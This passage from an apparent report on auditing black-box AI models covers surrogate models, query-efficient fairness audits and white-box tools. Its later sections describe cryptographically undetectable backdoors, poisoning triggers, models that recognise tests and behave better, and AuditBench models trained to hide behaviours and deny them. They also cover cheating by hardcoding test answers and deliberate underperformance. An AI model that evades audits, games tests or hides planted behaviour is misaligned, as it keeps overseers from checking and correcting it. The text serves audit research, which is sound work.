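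Most audits don't need a complete copy of the model. A regulator checking whether a hate-speech filter works equally well for two groups can ignore everything else the model does. Auditors therefore narrow the target to one task, one measure or one signal, which makes surrogates practical again but limits what the surrogates can show.

### Measuring a gap between two groups

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a single number with as few queries as possible. For a hate-speech filter, that number is the difference in AUC (area under the curve) between comments about one group and comments about another. AUC is the chance that the filter gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the filter scores two toxic comments 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.1, the toxic comment has the higher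 score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The researchers first tried the obvious approach, which is to train a surrogate on the filter's scores and calculate the gap from the surrogate's scores. They used BERT, a small and fairly old language model. After a few hundred queries, the surrogate's scores correlated strongly with the filter's, but its gap became accurate only after about 500 to 750 queries. Before that, the surrogate often showed which group the filter served worse but not by how much. Small errors in the scores can matter because AUC depends on their order. In the example above, a surrogate that scored the second toxic comment 0.51 instead of 0.4 would have an AUC of 1.

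The researchers therefore did not use this surrogate to guide the audit. Their method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), instead trains two surrogates that disagree as much as the evidence allows:

1. The auditor queries a few texts from each group, both toxic and harmless.
2. A program trains two BERT models to match every recorded score to within 0.01. It makes the gap between groups as large as possible in one model and as small as possible in the other.
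3. The two gaps form an interval, and its midpoint is the estimate.
4. The program runs both models on texts the auditor has not yet queried, and the auditor queries the 16 on which they differ most.
5. The auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 until the interval is narrow enough or the query budget runs out.

Neither model has to predict the filter's scores on new texts. Together they show where the recorded scores still leave room for different conclusions.

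The researchers tested BAFA on two systems. One was a hate-speech filter they had trained on deliberately wrong labels to create a gap of about 0.14. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which estimated people's occupations from short biographies and had a gap between men and women of only about 0.02 to 0.045. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error fell below a chosen limit.

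| Method | Filter, error below 0.05 | Filter, below 0.02 | GPT-4.1-mini, below 0.05 | GPT-4.1-mini, below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, balanced by group | 452 | 5,956 | 212 | 1,748 |
| Two surrogates, random queries | 137 | 457 | 210 | 512 |
| Two surrogates, chosen queries (BAFA) | 80 | 144 | 148 | 340 |

BAFA's best result is a 41-fold reduction in queries, from 5,956 with random sampling to 144. Most of the reduction comes from the way the two surrogates estimate the gap, since they needed only 457 queries even when the program chose texts at random. The test was also favourable, because the filter was itself a version of BERT. The figure of 5,956 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,268 to 7,652.

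The GPT-4.1-mini results are a better guide to auditing a commercial model. After 100 queries, BAFA's average error was 0.098, higher than the 0.058 for random sampling. After 250 queries, BAFA's error was lower, at 0.022 compared with 0.043. But an error of 0.02 is about as large as the smallest gap the researchers measured, so an auditor who stopped at 250 queries might not know whether a gap existed.

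BAFA's interval contained GPT-4.1-mini's true gap only 33% of the time, compared with 95% for the filter. It missed by only about 0.01 on average, but an auditor could not present the interval as a guarantee. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the misses to the mismatch between BERT and the much larger target model.

Saving queries also takes computing time. For GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA used about 17 seconds of processing per query, or just over an hour and a half for 340 queries. To find the true gap, the researchers had already collected GPT-4.1-mini's scores for the whole pool of about 50,000 biographies. An auditor with cheap, unrestricted access could do the same without a surrogate. BAFA is more useful when the system's owner limits queries or charges a lot for them.

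### Turning medical predictions into a formula

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, used far more queries for a different purpose, to measure how much each patient detail affects a language model's predictions. They invented 20,000 patients by choosing each detail at random from a wide range. They described each patient in a sentence, asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a single number, and fitted a simple formula to each model's answers.

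The details are unrelated to one another in the invented data, so the formula does not attribute one detail's effect to another, as it might with real records. But some of the invented patients have combinations of details that doctors would rarely see.

One experiment concerned the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Doctors estimate it from age, sex and the level of creatinine in the blood. An equation published in 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Researchers have since rejected this adjustment, and the 2021 version omits it. Han and colleagues fitted a formula of the same form to the language models' answers:

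GFR = constant × creatinine terms × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black).

The value of ε shows how much a model raises its estimate for a Black patient whose other details are the same.

| Source | ε | Estimate for a Black patient if a similar white patient gets 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 55 |
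| 2021 equation | None | 55 |

Doctors usually treat a GFR that stays below 60 as a sign of kidney disease, so an adjustment of this size could hide the disease. All three models are old, so the figures may not apply to their successors.

An auditor interested only in race could have found this effect with far fewer queries and no surrogate, by sending pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's race. The published confidence interval implies that GPT-4's answers typically differed from the formula by about 14%. With that much variation, 100 pairs would measure the effect of race to within about four percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a 15% increase from none.

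The formula is more useful for examining many factors at once. In an experiment on the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, the researchers varied 20 risk factors and collected ten answers per patient, or 200,000 from each model. Diabetes added 14.6 percentage points to the risk in GPT-4's formula, 8.3 in Claude's and 4.9 in Gemini's. Claude's coefficient for waist-to-hip ratio was about nine times as large as GPT-4's, but the difference in predicted risk was small. Raising the ratio by 0.1 added 0.39 points in Claude's formula and 0.04 in GPT-4's.

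These formulas only approximate the models, accounting for 68% to 88% of the variation in the models' answers about cardiovascular risk. They also have no lower limit, so GPT-4's formula gives a risk of about −12% for a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a blood pressure of 120/80 and good blood test results.

Han and colleagues also tested the formulas on the records of 357,113 people in the UK. GPT-4's formula was slightly better than two standard risk scores at ranking people by their risk of heart attack or stroke. This is evidence that the formula is accurate, but it doesn't show how closely the formula reproduces GPT-4's answers. The researchers also see it as an advantage that the formulas give smooth results, whereas the language models' own answers cluster around certain values. But an auditor might want to know about that clustering, which the formulas remove.

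The choice of formula also determines which faults an auditor can see. In an experiment on lung capacity, the researchers fitted separate formulas for men and women. GPT-4 lowered its estimate by 0.013 litres for Black men and 0.162 litres for Black women. A single formula with one term for race would have shown a reduction of about 0.09 litres for both, hiding that almost all of the effect was in women. Han and colleagues accept that finding no bias does not show that a model is unbiased, because the auditor may have left out an important input or used too simple a formula.

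### Judging an agent's actions with another model

A second model can also help an audit without imitating the audited model. Companies use language models as agents that issue refunds, query databases or write code, and a mistake may come to light only after the action has run. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses an open model to estimate whether each action is correct. The open model sees the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the action the agent proposes. It judges that action rather than predicting what the agent will do, and it is not trained on the agent's past behaviour. Its score comes from its own token probabilities; the agent's provider usually hides those of the agent.

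The researchers calculate the score in four ways:

- **Verdict:** they ask the open model whether the action is correct and compare its probabilities for "yes" and "no".
- **Likelihood:** they measure how probable the open model finds the exact values in the action, such as the amount of a refund.
- **Likelihood given the request:** they measure how much more probable those values become when the open model can see the user's request.
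- **Choice of tool:** they check whether the open model prefers the agent's tool to similar ones.

The third method corrects a weakness in the second. Suppose a customer asks for a $20 refund and the agent fills in the currency as "USD" and the amount as 20. The open model might give "USD" a 90% probability with or without the request, so the difference in log-probability is ln(0.9 / 0.9) = 0. If it gives the amount a 60% probability with the request and 1% without it, the difference is ln(0.6 / 0.01) ≈ 4.1. The request therefore strongly supports the amount, while the currency is just a common default.

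The researchers again used AUC, here the chance that a correct action scores higher than a wrong one. In their most striking result, from 139 solutions to difficult programming problems, the judge's verdict had an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. However, the judge in this test was a large open model, not one of the small ones they recommend for routine use. Across 2,439 actions from five other sets of tests, the AUC of a smaller judge's verdict was only 0.022 higher than that of the agent's stated confidence.

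The judge did better against resampling, in which an operator runs the agent several times and checks whether it gives the same answer. Two of the agents repeated the same action 94% to 96% of the time, even when it was wrong. For these agents, resampling had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the likelihood methods. For agents whose answers varied more, resampling reached 0.76 to 0.81, and the judge had no clear advantage.

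No single score works for every kind of error. When a request left out information that the action needed, the verdict's AUC was 0.517, barely better than chance. The likelihood score can even rate correct actions as more suspect than wrong ones, because a correct action sometimes needs an unusual value to which the open model assigns a low probability. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining the scores after using examples with known answers to check whether a high value of each score indicates a correct action or an error. The judge also cannot detect an error that depends on facts missing from the text it reads. If it shares a misconception with the agent, it may approve the mistake.

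The researchers also gave the agent the judge's score along with the result of each action. On a set of 193 command-line tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, while random numbers in place of the scores raised it by only about 4 points. On a second set, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers worked just as well. Without the random numbers as a control, the researchers would have credited the judge's scores for the improvement on the second set.

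### Predicting performance on new questions

Some researchers train one model to predict in advance how another will perform. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They compared three predictors of whether a model would answer correctly. The first used ratings of each question on 19 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge it required. The second used a numerical summary of the question's words, and the third was Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned on the full text.

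They first tested the predictors on new questions of familiar kinds, then on entire tasks and benchmarks that they left out of the training data. The table gives the average AUC across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar kinds of question | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Summary of its words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
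| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The fine-tuned model and the ratings were equally good on familiar questions, but the ratings held up better on new ones. An auditor who tested only on familiar questions would have missed this difference. On new benchmarks, the summary of words did slightly worse than guessing. Even the ratings became less reliable for reasoning models, with the AUC for OpenAI's o1 falling from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training questions covering more combinations of demands would reduce the decline.

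Predictions seem to transfer better between models than between subjects. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight language models to predict whether a given answer was right. It was correct 80.0% of the time for Phi-3-mini, which was not in the training data, compared with 78.7% for a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini. These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. On the same general-knowledge benchmark, the eight-model predictor was correct 83.6% of the time for Gemma3-27B, but always guessing "right" would have scored 78.8%.

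When the researchers moved the predictor from that benchmark to trivia questions, it still ranked answers well, but its probabilities became unreliable. Its calibration error, the average difference between its probabilities and the actual share of right answers, was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained on the trivia questions. Adjusting the probabilities with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031, so a small number of new queries can fix much of the problem.

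The predictor was about 7 percentage points less accurate when it saw only the question than when it also saw the model's answer, so part of its skill lies in checking answers rather than anticipating them. An auditor who wants to avoid querying the system has only the question, so the lower accuracy is the relevant one.

Xiao and colleagues also found that models were generally no better than other models at predicting whether their own answers were right. Other researchers have studied self-prediction for different behaviour:

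- *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a test in which a model predicts whether it will refuse a request, then receives the same request in a new conversation. The test uses 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each with two rewordings. An auditor could use the same procedure to check an outside predictor of refusals.
- In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. Both improved substantially, including on a different kind of test in which the prompt contained a planted hint. The paper notes that earlier training of this type had generalised only narrowly, for instance from one format of hint to another.

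Neither approach replaces an outside surrogate, because most auditors cannot retrain the system they are examining, and asking it to predict its own behaviour still uses a query.

### When a surrogate saves queries

An auditor can use a surrogate to send fewer queries to the original model, then correct the surrogate's result with the original's answers. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot fails on a set of 100,000 prompts. The surrogate fails on 8% of them. The auditor then sends 500 randomly chosen prompts to the chatbot and finds that it fails on these 2 percentage points more often than the surrogate does. The estimate for the chatbot is 8% + 2% = 10%. A poor surrogate makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the correction uses the chatbot's own answers to a random sample of the prompts.

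The saving depends on how often the two disagree about whether a prompt leads to failure. If the auditor queries only the chatbot, the variance per query is

0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

If the auditor uses the surrogate and the two disagree on a share D of prompts, the variance is

D − 0.02².

With 5% disagreement, this is about 0.05, so the auditor needs about 45% fewer queries for the same precision. Above about 9% disagreement, the correction adds more noise than the surrogate removes, and the auditor would do better to query the chatbot alone or give the surrogate less weight.

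*CELEUS* (2026) describes a related method, in which a smaller model such as Llama-3-8B supplies scores for prompts that the auditor has not sent to a larger one such as Llama-3-70B. The resulting certificate still concerns the larger model's error rate. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), a surrogate only helps generate the prompts, and the target answers all of them, so the surrogate does not need to behave like the target.

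Querying the system directly is better when the auditor has a narrow question or needs only a rough estimate. To find out whether a chatbot refuses a particular request, the auditor can send the request a few times, whereas a surrogate gives only a prediction that someone still has to check. For a rough estimate, with an error limit of 0.05, BAFA saved only 64 queries to GPT-4.1-mini compared with random sampling.

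A second model is more useful when the auditor can't check every case and has to choose among them. Zhao and colleagues planted one wrong action in each of many action sequences and allowed a review of only one action per sequence. Reviewing the action with the lowest score led to a repair 92% of the time on one benchmark and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for a random action.

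## Behaviour that queries miss

Every surrogate described so far learned from answers an auditor had collected, so it could not learn behaviour that never appeared in them. The auditor may not have sent an input that causes the behaviour. In other cases, the system's owner or the system itself responds differently during an audit. Access to the weights might help with both problems, but experiments on language models have had mixed results.

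### A trigger seen once in a million inputs

Suppose a lending system wrongly refuses one application in a million, whenever the applicant's details match an unusual combination. If an auditor trains a surrogate on answers to N randomly chosen applications, the chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

| Applications in the training data | Chance of at least one trigger | Average number of triggers |
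|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% | 10 |

A surrogate trained on 100,000 answers most likely has no example of a fault that affects one application in a million. Measuring its fidelity is unlikely to reveal the fault, because the surrogate can match the original on 999,999 of every million applications, and a held-out test of 3,000 applications has only a 0.3% chance of including the trigger. A lender that handled 10 million applications a year would still make the mistake about ten times.

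A surrogate may not learn a trigger even if the training data include it. Suppose a million recorded answers contain one triggered refusal, and the surrogate gives that refusal a probability of 1%. The cross-entropy penalty for this answer is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, which adds only 0.0000046 to the average over all the answers, so correcting the error would barely reduce the training loss. Even if the surrogate memorises the refusal, that single example doesn't show which details of the application caused it. If the application contains 25 details, any of about 34 million combinations (2²⁵ − 1) could be the trigger.

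The auditor can learn more from that one example than the training program can, by resubmitting the application 25 times and changing a different detail each time. If the trigger requires particular values in several details at once, changing any one of those details makes the refusal disappear. Noticing the example is the hard part, because a surrogate that disagrees with the original on 1% of a million answers leaves 10,000 disagreements to sort through, and nearly all of them will be the surrogate's own errors.

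Someone who plants a trigger can make it far rarer than one in a million. Five tokens chosen at random from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary form one of about 8 × 10²⁵ possible phrases. As with the combination lock, an auditor has no realistic chance of finding the right one if nearly correct guesses give no sign of being close.

### Backdoors that no feasible set of queries can find

A backdoor is a planted trigger together with the behaviour it causes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that queries cannot reveal some backdoors, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan classifier, then tests it on applications the bank has kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has added a backdoor, and secretly sells applicants small changes to their details,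 such as the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

A simple backdoor of this kind might approve any application whose last two digits match a checksum of the rest. About one random application in 100 would match, so the bank would soon notice. The researchers replaced the checksum with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

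1. The company creates a secret key for making signatures and a public key for checking them.
2. It adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, the classifier gives its usual answer. If it is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants.
4. For a paying customer, the company uses the secret key to work out the right digits.

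If exactly one 256-bit signature is valid for each message, a random guess succeeds once in 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷.

The theorem holds for any procedure for training a classifier, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. An auditor who can query both the original classifier and the one with the backdoor cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ. Collecting applications that the company has already signed does not help either, because they do not reveal how to sign a new one.

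Collecting more training data would not solve this problem, because any answers the auditor could feasibly collect would be the same with or without the backdoor. A surrogate trained on those answers would therefore be the same too, and better training methods or better-chosen queries would not change that.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, so a reader of the classifier's description can see it but could not produce an input that triggers it. For two simple kinds of network, the researchers also built backdoors that no efficient method can detect from the weights and training data. Both kinds have one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly but tampers with the random numbers.

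One of these proofs assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other assumes the same about sparse PCA, the statistical problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. Unlike the signature version, both constructions let outsiders learn how to trigger the backdoor. The company triggers it by adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor too.

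The theorem about weights does not cover today's language models, because developers normally train all of a network's layers. The researchers describe their construction as a proof of concept. The theorem about queries is much more general, but it shows only that someone could build such a backdoor, not how often anyone does.

Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One is to make several copies of each input, add different random noise to each copy, and average the classifier's answers. This needs only queries and works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it. The client can also supply the random numbers for training and require a cryptographic proof that the company used them in the agreed procedure.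 This works when the company provides only computing power, but is much harder to arrange when the company also decides how to train the model.

A more recent result limits what an attacker can hide through training data alone. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who plants a trigger only by changing the answers attached to training examples. The model then has to learn the attacker's secret rule from those examples. If an ordinary training run can learn the rule, an auditor can learn it too by running the same procedure on as many labelled examples, and if no efficient method can learn it, the attacker's training run will also fail. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and the auditor's success rose together on one easily learned rule, and neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically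 hard.

In this argument, the auditor already has many inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not supply these labelled inputs, and suggests they may come from deliberate attacks on the model or investigations after an incident. If an attacker used 1,000 triggered examples and one input in a million contains the trigger, an auditor sending random queries would need about a billion queries to collect that many.

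### Answers that change for the auditor

A system's owner doesn't need cryptography to hide behaviour from an auditor who is easy to recognise. If auditors use a known account or a standard set of questions, the owner can give them better answers than ordinary users get. A surrogate trained on those answers copies a version of the system that the public never uses.

Training on records from real users avoids this problem, but the surrogate may then reproduce a real fault that does not appear when the auditor replays it through their own account. Following the usual rule, the auditor would dismiss the fault as an error in the surrogate.

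Auditors can look for such differences by asking a random sample of customers to share their applications and results, then resubmitting the same applications themselves. If the owner treats 5% of applications differently and the system is otherwise consistent, the chance that 100 applications all give matching results is

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%.

If the system's answers vary at random, the auditor has to compare approval rates, which takes a larger sample. If the owner changes the answers only for a small group, most of the sample should come from that group. Either way, the resubmitted applications have to look like ordinary ones.

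This comparison cannot detect an owner who has trained the system to pass the expected tests, because everybody then gets the same answers. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) warn in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* that companies are prone to do this without fixing the underlying problem. The auditor's best protection is to keep some tests secret and write new ones for each audit. In the fairwashing example with elves and ogres, the bank only had to choose the applicants, without changing its answers.

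Language models may also recognise a test from its content, without anyone having told them to look for one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found signs of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They trained one model to describe Claude's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Some descriptions indicated that Claude had identified a conversation as a test, but its responses did not mention this, so an auditor reading only the responses would have missed it. The researchers supported the finding with other methods.

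Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if it does, the audit's results will be biased. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 2% of ordinary conversations and in 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of an auditor's prompts, the auditor will measure a rate of

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%,

about a seventh of the true figure. Sending more prompts of the same kind will only make the auditor more confident in the wrong number. If more realistic prompts reduced recognition to 50%, the measured rate would rise to 1.05%. A surrogate has the same bias if the auditor trains it on these answers, and it may not even preserve the original's ability to recognise tests.

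### AuditBench: comparing tools for finding hidden behaviour

When a model's outputs mislead in these ways, auditors can also examine its internal activity. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tested this approach on 56 language models with known hidden behaviours. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that the researchers had trained to behave in one of 14 ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appeared in many responses. Others, such as inventing citations on AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in certain contexts.

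The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour. Half the models learned it from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to the behaviour, using one of two methods. The first trained the model to imitate responses that did not reveal the behaviour. The second also penalised confessions, which made the models harder to question.

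The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this audit 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

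Three of the tools gave the agent unusual ways to query the target:

- **Prefilling:** the agent writes the first words of the target's response, and the target continues from there.
- **User sampling:** the target writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Text completion:** the target continues a piece of plain text, without the usual chat format.

Each of these also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

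| Tool added to chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Queries | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Queries | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Queries | 51.6% |
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Queries | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri, an automated auditing program | Queries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

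None of the white-box tools did as well overall as the three scaffolded tools. The white-box tools included steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs; sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into features people can interpret; and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about it.

Anyone who has the weights can also use all the query tools, so the results compare particular tools and do not show that access to the weights is worth less than access to queries. Much of the difference came from the helper model, because without it the three query tools were no better than ordinary chat. The best query tools also required writing the model's response or removing the chat format, which a normal chat window does not allow. An auditor limited to chat should expect results closer to 35.5%.

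The training method made a large difference to how much the white-box tools helped:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessions | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

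The query tools' success also depended on how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two groups trained on documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles the way these models learned the behaviour. For models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who had tried these tools only on the easiest models would greatly overestimate them. Nobody knows which of the four groups most resembles a commercial model with an unintended fault.

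A tool could also produce the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating. The researchers expect more capable agents to make better use of their tools.

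White-box tools sometimes revealed what chat missed. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. In the version trained on documents and imitation, the agent discovered this scepticism in one of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, so the auditor could have found the behaviour without access to the weights.

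Another group of models gave only positive feedback to users who were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An auditor who never claimed to work there would not trigger the behaviour and would see nothing odd. No white-box tool helped, but scaffolded user sampling, in which the target writes the user's messages, led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The target produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The agent then asked the same questions as an employee of different companies and compared the answers. The queries succeeded because they drew out traces of the training data, which random questions would not have done.

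Narrower conditions can defeat such methods. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits failed to expose models loyal to one politician unless the auditors knew which politician, and rarely succeeded even then.

AuditBench's scoring is also generous. One correct guess in ten counts as a success, and every model has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. In the stroke-trial audit, a similar list of suspected problems was much less reliable when the model had no planted flaw. AuditBench's models may also be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training like theirs tends to leave a clear trace in a network's internal activity.

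### Using the weights to test a suspected fault

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit needs access to the model's weights, which lets auditors search more widely for failures and study their causes. One example is the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in each input. For a scoring model with 1,000 numerical inputs, estimating the gradient takes at least 1,001 queries per applicant, whereas an auditor with the weights can calculate it in one backward pass through the network. The auditor can then change the inputs in the direction that moves the score fastest, and repeat. This works poorly for finding a trigger that has no effect until every part of it is present, because the score doesn't change gradually as parts are added.

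In a study published in January 2026, Cyberey and colleagues used access to model weights to test whether language models relied on protected attributes such as gender in four simulated tasks, covering court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. Auditors who rely on queries usually change explicit words, such as replacing "he" with "she", and compare the decisions. This can miss bias if the model infers gender from other details, such as an occupation.

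Their method changes the model's internal representation of gender instead:

1. The auditor runs the model on texts that suggest gender to different degrees and finds a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to gender. This direction is the steering vector.
2. The auditor removes explicit references to gender from the test applications.
3. As the model reads each application, the auditor removes the part of its internal activity that lies along the steering vector and adds a chosen amount back.
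4. The auditor measures how much the model's decision changes.

If h is the internal activity, v the steering vector and λ the chosen amount, step 3 is

new h = (h − the part of h along v) + λv.

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, h = (3, 2), and that v = (2, 0). Removing the part of h along v leaves (0, 2). Adding λv then gives (2, 2) when λ is 1 and (−2, 2) when λ is −1. The second number, which might represent the applicant's income, stays at 2. Real models use thousands of numbers and do not separate concepts this neatly, but the researchers report that their method had little effect on other relevant information and isolated the attribute better than changing words did.

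Using this method, the researchers consistently found that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where the usual word changes suggested little or no bias. Steering might have put the models into states that no real application would produce, so this alone would not prove that real applicants would be treated unfairly. But the white-box test gave the researchers a reason to keep looking, and when they altered the text in a different way, they found bias in the outputs that the first queries had missed.

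The AuditBench agent had to work out what was wrong with a model from an enormous range of possibilities, whereas Cyberey and colleagues had already chosen the attribute and needed only to measure its effect. Weight access appears more useful for the second task, at least with the tools available in early 2026. Queries do not always succeed at the first task, though. Sheshadri and colleagues point to an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

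White-box tools have since improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed verbal descriptions of a model's internal activity, which helped AI agents outperform the baselines on an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model. The agents could succeed without seeing that model's training data. The descriptions may still be wrong, because the training used to produce them rewards accurate reconstruction of the activity and does not directly reward truthful explanations.

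Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in models before and after additional training. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making models "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An auditor who only asked the models questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Comparing neurons requires access to the model both before and after the additional training, which an outside auditor may not have.

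### Running a network without understanding it

Emulator developers who decapped a chip and traced its circuit could usually simulate the circuit exactly, apart from analogue effects such as those of the 6502's opcode 8B. An auditor with a network's weights does not need to photograph or trace anything, because the weights are the complete program. Running them reproduces the model, including every trigger, with only small rounding differences.

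But even a perfect copy shows the triggered behaviour only when it gets the right input. If the auditor runs the weights on 100,000 random prompts, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million trigger is 9.5%, the same as with queries. The auditor can run more prompts without the owner knowing or setting a limit, so the owner also can't give auditors special answers. To find the trigger other than by chance, however, the auditor has to understand how the network works.

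Tracing a chip helped people to understand it because engineers had designed its parts for particular purposes. When people found that the 6502's step counter could get stuck, for example, they already knew what the counter was for. Training set the values of the 70 billion weights in Llama 3.3 70B, and nobody assigned each one a purpose, so researchers have to work out afterwards what groups of them do.

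Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that over the past year the team had moved from this goal towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already used tools that do this to monitor its models, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

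Lindsey also gave a reason auditors may need such tools more in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, a surrogate trained on its text can copy less of how the model reached its answers.

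Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, turning from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

Some researchers are less doubtful about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make them hard to interpret individually. Cammarata attributes the best-known evidence for this to flaws in an old image model and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in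 its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the essay's overall view as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, an auditor looking for a trigger would also need to know how the neurons work together.

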